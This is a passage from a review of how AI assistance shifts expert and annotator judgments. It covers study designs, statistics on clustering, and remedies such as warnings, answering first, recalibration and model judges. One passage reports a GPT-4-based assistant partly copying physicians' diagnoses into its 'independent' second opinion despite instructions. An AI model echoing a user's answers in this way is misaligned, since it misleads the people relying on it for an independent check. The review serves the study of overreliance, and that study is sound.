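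In crossovers that use the same items twice, people may also remember their earlier answers. Some studies avoid this by showing each person an item only once. In one part of *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, 107 radiologists each read 60 chest X-ray cases. They read 15 with AI and the patient's clinical history, 15 with only the AI, 15 with only the history and 15 with neither. Gutiérrez and colleagues likewise never gave an annotator the same video twice. Such studies can estimate the average effect of AI, but they can't show whether a particular person would have judged a particular item differently without it.

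*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study in which nine readers saw all the scans on two occasions, on average 45 days apart. On each occasion, they read half of the scans with AI and the other half without. A general change between the two occasions therefore affects both conditions. However, the AI could still influence how a reader approaches the unaided scans in the same session.

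### Working with AI first and alone afterwards

A study of carryover needs a phase with AI followed by a phase without it. But if everyone goes through both phases in that order, the effect of exposure can't be separated from the effect of time.

*AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* had physicians work on 30 brain scans with AI and then, three weeks later, on the same 30 without it. The researchers chose this order because they expected any remaining familiarity with the scans to help in the later session, making the AI look less useful than it was. This is a cautious choice if familiarity is the only problem. But if the physicians had come to rely on the AI, they would have done worse without it, making the AI look more useful than it was. The study can't show which bias was larger.

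A comparison group that never uses the AI helps separate the AI's effect from ordinary drift, which makes the tissue-sample experiments by Vicente and Matute more convincing than studies without one. Random assignment also matters. In a trial at the AI company Anthropic, reported by Scientific American, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%.

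Because assignment was random, the AI is the likely cause of the gap. But the quiz covered what the engineers had learned from the task, so the result suggests that those who used AI learned less rather than that they lost a skill they already had. To show a loss, the researchers would have had to test the same skill before and after the task.

### Random exposure between two unaided rounds

Ho and Min propose an alternative to the ordinary crossover, in which researchers assign people at random again for the second session, regardless of what they did in the first. Some people then work alone twice. Comparing them with people who go from AI to working alone reveals the carryover. With an unaided round at the start, this becomes the strongest design for finding out whether AI has changed an expert's judgment:

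1. All the experts label the same set of items without AI.
2. A random half of them label a second set with AI suggestions. The other half label that set without suggestions.
3. All the experts label the first set again, without AI.

The unexposed group has to do the work in the middle step. If its members took a break instead, the two groups would differ in practice and fatigue as well as in exposure.

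The researchers also run the AI on the first set of items, but don't show anyone the results. They can then look at items on which an expert's first label differed from the AI's. Suppose there are 100 such items per expert. On average, with made-up numbers, the experts do the following in the last round:

| Experts | Move to the AI's label | Move to some other label | Keep their first label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
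| Exposed to AI | 30 | 4 | 66 |
| Not exposed | 18 | 16 | 66 |

Suppose experts who saw an AI's suggestions changed their labels to match on 30% of the items, and experts who never saw the suggestions moved to the same labels on 18%. The estimated effect of exposure is the difference, 12 percentage points. A study with only the exposed group might report the full 30% as experts adopting the AI's view.

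Counting changes would have missed this effect, because each group changed 34 labels and exposure affected only what they changed them to. A tired group may also change more labels than a rested one without moving closer to the AI's labels. The direction of the changes is therefore better evidence of AI influence than their number.

Experts can move towards an AI's labels without having seen them, partly because of regression to the mean, which probably also affected the second scores for the disputed Estonian texts. Suppose an expert is unsure about a certain kind of comment and calls it offensive 80% of the time, more or less at random, while the AI always calls it offensive. Out of 100 such comments, she disagrees with the AI on about 20 in the first round. In the second round she again has an 80% chance of calling each comment offensive, so she switches to the AI's label on about 16 of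 those 20.

If researchers look only at the disagreements, she appears to have adopted the AI's view in 80% of cases. But she also switched away from it on 16 of the 80 comments where she used to agree, and her overall standard has not changed. Researchers who select the disagreements are selecting the occasions when she gave her less usual answer. The unexposed group shows how much switching to expect from this selection alone, so subtracting its rate removes the effect.

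Experts may also switch to the AI's label because they have learned something and the AI was right. If the right answers are known, the items that the AI got wrong can help rule this out, as with wrong pre-annotations.

How certain the 12-point estimate is depends on the number of experts as well as the number of items. Labels from one person tend to resemble each other, since some people change their minds readily and others hardly ever do. Statisticians call this clustering. With 20 experts in each group and 100 items per expert, there are 2,000 decisions per group, but they contain less information than 2,000 decisions by different people:

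effective number of decisions = actual number / [1 + (items per expert − 1) × correlation within an expert]

If the correlation is only 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and the 2,000 decisions carry about as much information as 336 independent ones. The estimated effect would then range from about 6 to 18 points, rather than the 9 to 15 found by ignoring the correlation. Adding more experts would narrow this range a lot, while adding more items per expert would help very little.

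Studies vary in how well they account for clustering. Gutiérrez and colleagues allowed for differences between annotators and between videos when they estimated the time saved by AI suggestions, and got a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 33%. In their main analysis, Baltay and colleagues allowed for repeated decisions by the same student, but not for all the students judging the same 50 X-rays. In the Duke study, postdocs and students rated the same ideas as the faculty member whose lab or field matched theirs. Their ratings may therefore be correlated, which would mean the 63 researchers provided less evidence than 63 unrelated people would have.

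With only a few experts, researchers could randomise items within each person, so that every expert sees AI suggestions for some items and not for others. Differences between experts then cancel out, and the design works well if the AI affects only the items on which it makes a suggestion. But an expert who has learned a general rule from the AI will apply it to all the items, so the two sets would look alike and the study would miss the effect.

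Experts who remember their first labels may repeat them to be consistent, which makes both groups look more stable than they are and can hide a real change in standards. A longer gap between the unaided rounds gives experts more time to forget, but it also leaves more time for other things to change. In a randomised study, those changes should affect both groups.

If the exposed experts see the AI's suggestions in the middle step for the same items they will judge again, they may later repeat answers they remember without having changed their standards. If they see suggestions only for new items of the same kind, they can't remember the AI's answers to the repeated items, so any movement towards those answers suggests that they have learned a more general rule. A study could include both repeated items that the experts have seen the AI label and repeated items that they haven't. An expert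 who moves towards the AI only on the items she has seen it label is probably remembering its answers. If she also moves towards it on the others, she has probably changed how she judges.

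## Procedures that prevent or correct the shift

A team can try to protect people's judgments before they see any AI output, while they judge an item, between rounds, or when the team later analyses the labels. Many of the experiments on warnings and forced deliberation tested students and lay people, though a few tested physicians. Much of the advice about what to do between rounds comes from annotation projects that didn't use AI.

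### Warning people beforehand

The simplest remedy is a one-sentence warning that the AI makes mistakes, which should make people check suggestions they would otherwise accept. Vicente and Matute tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using the same made-up tissue task as their earlier study. Participants classified 60 samples with an AI's labels on the screen and then 25 without them. The AI was always wrong about one type of sample, which made up ten of the 60, and right about the rest.

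The first experiment had 175 university students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the others saw no figure. The second had 198 people from Prolific, who all read that AI can help reduce human error. Half also read a warning that AI is not infallible and can be biased. The third repeated this with 243 people from Prolific and added a group that read the warning but always worked alone.

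These were the error rates on the type of sample that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment and group | First phase (AI on, except where noted) | Second phase (no AI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second: warned | 17% | 14% |
| Second: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Third: warned | 32% | 15% |
| Third: not warned | 35% | 24% |
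| Third: warned, no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group given no figure, but only in the later part of the assisted phase. The groups did not differ significantly after the AI was removed. Errors did not differ significantly between the two wordings at any point, so the paper's advice to stress the error rate rather than the accuracy has little support.

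The warning worked best in the second experiment, where warned participants made significantly fewer errors overall than unwarned ones. In the third, the two groups did not differ significantly in either phase, and both made far more errors with the AI than people working alone. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning helped after the AI was removed, because only the unwarned group then differed significantly from people who had always worked alone. This evidence is weak because the warned group's error rate was also more than twice that of people working alone. That difference was not significant only because of a strict correction for multiple comparisons, without which the p-value would be about 0.04.

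The three experiments combined give more support to the title's claim that warnings mitigate the problem. In all three, warned participants made fewer errors in the unassisted phase. Pooling the published averages, with the "20% wrong" group counted as the warned group in the first experiment, gives a reduction of about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 17). So lay people who are warned probably repeat an AI's mistakes less often, but they still repeat some.

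Warnings made no clear difference to how people classified evenly split samples. In the first experiment, people told that the AI was "20% wrong" classified 45% of these samples in line with its bias, compared with 54% for people given no figure. In the second, the shares were 59% with a warning and 66% without. Neither difference was significant.

A general warning also leaves out where the AI goes wrong, which is the most useful information. The students who saw no figure copied the mistake most often, even though their estimate of the AI's error rate (22%) was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate.

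The warnings did not make participants reject more of the AI's correct labels, but the samples it labeled correctly were so easy that nearly everyone got them right. On harder items, a warning could make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 experiment in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, found almost no benefit from warning analysts about anchoring. Six analysts, whose work the paper treats as expert, marked which of 13 topics appeared in passages from American school improvement plans. They agreed with a language model's labels 54.6% of the time when working alone and 73.4% when they saw its suggestions. Adding a written instruction to be sceptical because of anchoring lowered agreement to 71.4%, removing only about a tenth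 of the increase.

This result is closer to Vicente and Matute's than it looks. In their third experiment, the only one with a group working alone, the warning lowered the error rate in the assisted phase from 35% to 32%, compared with 4% for people working alone. The warning therefore removed about a tenth of the increase in errors, similar to the reduction in Akter and colleagues' study. Vicente and Matute's warned participants did better mainly after the AI was removed, and Akter and colleagues did not include a later phase without the AI.

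The studies also counted different things. Vicente and Matute counted known errors, while Akter and colleagues counted all agreement with the model. If the instruction had led analysts to reject only the wrong suggestions, total agreement might have fallen very little. The tasks also differed in how easily people could check a label. Someone who doubts a label on a tissue sample can look again and see which colour is more common, but an analyst who doubts that a passage is about "academic goals" can't check it that way. Finally, the analysts reached the warned condition last, after they had already worked with the model's suggestions. There were also only six of them, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

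### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If people record their own answer to an item before seeing the AI's, they can compare the two. The team also gets a label made without sight of the AI's answer to that item.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each classroom scenario, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In 12 scenarios, two of the three groups saw AI recommendations. Half of the recommendations matched an expert panel's answers, and half contained a plausible but serious error.

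| | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when the advice was good | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it did about as well as the third group, which had no AI. When the advice was good, they did not do significantly worse than trainees who saw it before answering, but the study can't rule out a moderate disadvantage (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13).

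The overall benefit of answering first depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment the AI was wrong half the time, so answering first raised average accuracy from about 52% to 59%. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, accuracy would rise only from 63.3% to 64.0%. If the AI were wrong less than about 6% of the time, answering first would slightly lower accuracy, assuming the one-point difference with good advice is real.

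Results from physicians are less favourable to answering first. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians worked through difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The researchers had not inserted any errors into the analysis, and the model alone scored at least as well as either group, so the physicians had less need to guard against bad advice.

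Answering first also had an unexpected drawback. Those physicians gave the model their own answers along with the case, and its second opinion partly copied them, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of the sampled cases. When the model received only the case, its list contained all three diagnoses from a physician working on the same case 3% of the time.

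A team can avoid the shift by giving the model only the case and hiding its result until the expert has answered. Neither then influences the other's first judgment, but the expert still has to do the full work on every case.

Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's advice did not clearly protect the six breast radiologists in the study by Abbate and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* explains that the study measured bias separately for each order of work. When the AI's advice came first, the radiologists followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases. When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct reading to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180.

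These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes cases that the radiologists might have misread without any advice. The second is more worrying, since it covers only correct readings that they abandoned. They may have done so because the researchers had moved the AI's category by just one step, which made its advice look reasonable. An expert who has already chosen a category may still accept a neighbouring one.

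Some researchers still recommend the procedure. In an interview with the medical publication AJMC (2026), a researcher named Bernstein said one possible solution is to have radiologists interpret images twice, first without AI and then with it.

### Other ways to force deliberation

Deciding first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

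*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test of three procedures that delay the AI's answer. In an online experiment, 199 people had to ask for the answer, wait for it, or give their own first. These procedures reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and a simple explanation straight away. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't.

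The steps also have drawbacks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that they also made people rely less on the AI when it was right. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. In a real project, annotators might click through them without thinking.

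These steps do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on the participants.

If people get advice only on request, those who are confidently wrong may not ask for it, and those who are unsure may copy it. In the trial with physicians in Pakistan, consulting ChatGPT was optional, yet flawed recommendations still lowered their scores.

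Explanations seem to reduce overreliance when people can check them quickly. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations had this effect only when checking took less effort than solving the problem. This fits the earlier clinical results, in which marked areas on mammograms helped radiologists, but fluent written explanations could mislead lay people.

### Recalibration and breaks between rounds

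Recalibration is meant to correct judgments that have already shifted. Before each round, annotators judge reference items with settled answers, see where they went wrong, and adjust. The answers must come from people who had not seen the AI's labels, or the exercise will teach annotators the AI's standard. The set of items also has to be fairly large. For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, a score on 50 items has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so many moderate shifts would go undetected.

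*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) tested whether performance feedback helped radiologists use AI to diagnose prostate cancer from MRI scans. In the first study, they diagnosed 75 cases, saw the AI's prediction for each and then gave a final answer. Before the second, they received detailed feedback on their own performance. The feedback did not significantly improve their results with the AI. However, in the second study they also saw the AI's predictions before giving any diagnosis, so the effect of feedback can't be separated from the effect of the new order. The experiment also measured how well radiologists used the AI, so it doesn't show whether feedback can undo a shift in their unaided judgment.

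Feedback may fail even when people get it for every case. The physicians who treated fictitious patients saw every outcome but still believed the AI's meaningless labels. Vinas and colleagues had not told them whether anyone had validated the AI, and suggest that the physicians probably assumed someone had. Feedback might work better if it showed which kind of case the AI gets wrong.

Reviewing the guidelines is standard practice when annotators disagree. It seemed to help the linguistics students who labelled enthymemes, but they were learning a new task and had no AI suggestions. If everyone on a team has used the same model, discussion could reinforce the shift, because their judgments may all have shifted in the same way and they may write that shift into the guidelines. They could check their judgments against guidelines and worked examples written before they started using the AI.

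Including people who have not seen the AI's output probably helps. In the first stage of Akter and colleagues' study, two analysts who worked alone proposed 15 topics for the school plans. Two who saw the model's eight topics proposed eight, and two who saw the same topics with a warning proposed 11. All six then met and agreed on 13 topics, five of which were missing from the model's list. They also discarded two of the model's topics as too broad. The study had no comparison meeting without the two unexposed analysts, so their contribution is uncertain.

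In blind re-annotation, people who have not seen the AI's labels judge a sample again. In the study of knee X-rays, for example, fresh labels suggested that the existing ones had exaggerated the benefit of AI help. Blind labels can reveal such a problem and replace doubtful labels, but they do not change the original annotators' standards. They also require a second group of experts, who may already share the model's tendencies if they use it elsewhere.

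Periods of work without AI might let people recover their own standards or keep up their skills. In the tissue experiments, errors in most groups fell soon after the AI was removed, though unwarned participants in the third experiment still made four times as many errors as people who had never used it. The Norwegian endoscopists found polyps about as often after they stopped using AI as before they started. Neither study tested breaks as a remedy, because neither compared people who took breaks with people who kept using the AI.

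Occasional work without AI may not prevent deskilling. The Polish endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and they found fewer adenomas in those than they had before. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote that study, said in June 2026 that there is no established solution to deskilling.

### Keeping an unassisted sample

A team that can't prevent a shift can still measure it by hiding the AI's suggestions on a random sample of items. Suppose annotators label 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them without suggestions. They call 26% offensive when they see suggestions and 20% when they don't. Because the sample is random, the best estimate of the suggestions' effect is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points if the labels are independent. With only 100 unassisted comments, the margin would be about 8 points, and the team could not tell whether the suggestions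 had any effect.

The team can then report 20% as the share of offensive comments and test its models against the unassisted labels only. Assisted labels would inflate the models' scores, as they did in the New York experiment. The team can use the sample to correct totals and test scores, but not to identify which of the other 9,000 labels are wrong.

Carryover can distort the comparison. For example, if it raised the unassisted share to 23%, the effect would seem to be only 3 percentage points. Comparing against a separate group that never sees the suggestions, or against labels collected before the AI was introduced, avoids this problem.

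Labeling without AI suggestions can take longer, but a team needs to do it only for a sample of items. Having annotators decide before they see each suggestion requires full unaided work on every item.

### Sending cases to the more reliable judge

Another approach is to give each case to either the AI or a person. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. If people can't correct such errors, dividing the cases may work better than showing them the AI's answers.

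In learning to defer, a system makes this division itself. It estimates how likely the model and the expert each are to be right about a case, and passes the case to the expert if she is at least as likely to be right. Most such systems assume that her reliability never changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets it vary over time. If the model has an 85% chance of being right about a scan, the system might send the scan to a radiologist in the morning, when she is right 90% of the time, but leave it to the model in the afternoon, when she is tired and right only 80% of the time.

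Their system learns the typical pattern of an expert's performance and can also use her recent results on cases it has sent her. The researchers tested it mainly on simulated experts. In one test, the simulated experts classified photographs, with their accuracy modeled on that of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for one that ignored changes over time. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 points. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

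Most of the improvement came from knowing the typical pattern in advance. Withholding the expert's recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Recent results mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern, but the system gets them only for cases it sends her. If it stops sending her cases, it can't detect that she has recovered.

Mou and colleagues modelled fatigue and practice, but a shift caused by AI would be harder to handle. The system that assigns cases has to check the expert's judgments against an answer key. If the key comes from people who used the same AI, an expert who adopts the AI's mistakes will seem to become more reliable, and the system will send her more cases. Dividing the work also helps most when the expert and the model make different mistakes, so there is less to gain from asking her as her judgment moves towards the model's.

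Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use the records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only to decide who handles a case.

### Why model judges do not solve the problem

Replacing the annotators with a model would remove fatigue and deference, but a model's standards can also shift during a session. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals. Each model judged 63 test items in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier judgments. The earlier judgments were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed.

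The earlier judgments changed the model's most common verdict in 15.3% of comparisons. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because models do not always repeat their answers. Overall, the effect was small, changing the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points. It was roughly twice as large for items on which the model's verdict varied when it judged them alone, which are the items for which a team most needs a stable judge. Five earlier judgments had about as much effect as fifty.

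The direction of the shift is unclear, though the evidence that earlier judgments affect models' answers is stronger. Temkit writes that earlier judgments push models towards "no", even when those judgments are evenly mixed. But by the paper's formula, the negative scores after mostly-"no" and mixed histories mean that the models answered "no" less often. In a separate check of two models' probabilities on the code questions, "yes" also became more likely after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories.

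Temkit recommends starting a new conversation with the model for every item. This costs more because the model has to process the instructions each time, but it prevents the shift more completely than any procedure available for people, who can't forget earlier items on request. Where it is too expensive, he suggests mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no", which reduces the shift but doesn't remove it.

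A fresh conversation doesn't help if the model changes between rounds. Temkit notes that a provider may update a model without changing its name, so a team that repeats an evaluation months later may unknowingly use a different judge. Fixed model versions and repeated control items guard against this, much as control items do with people.

A stable model can also be consistently wrong, and its mistakes may resemble those of the model it is judging. On the New York quotations, for example, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than with unassisted people. To find out whether a model judge is accurate, a team has to compare its labels with human labels, which are a fair test only if the annotators had not already been influenced by the model's answers.
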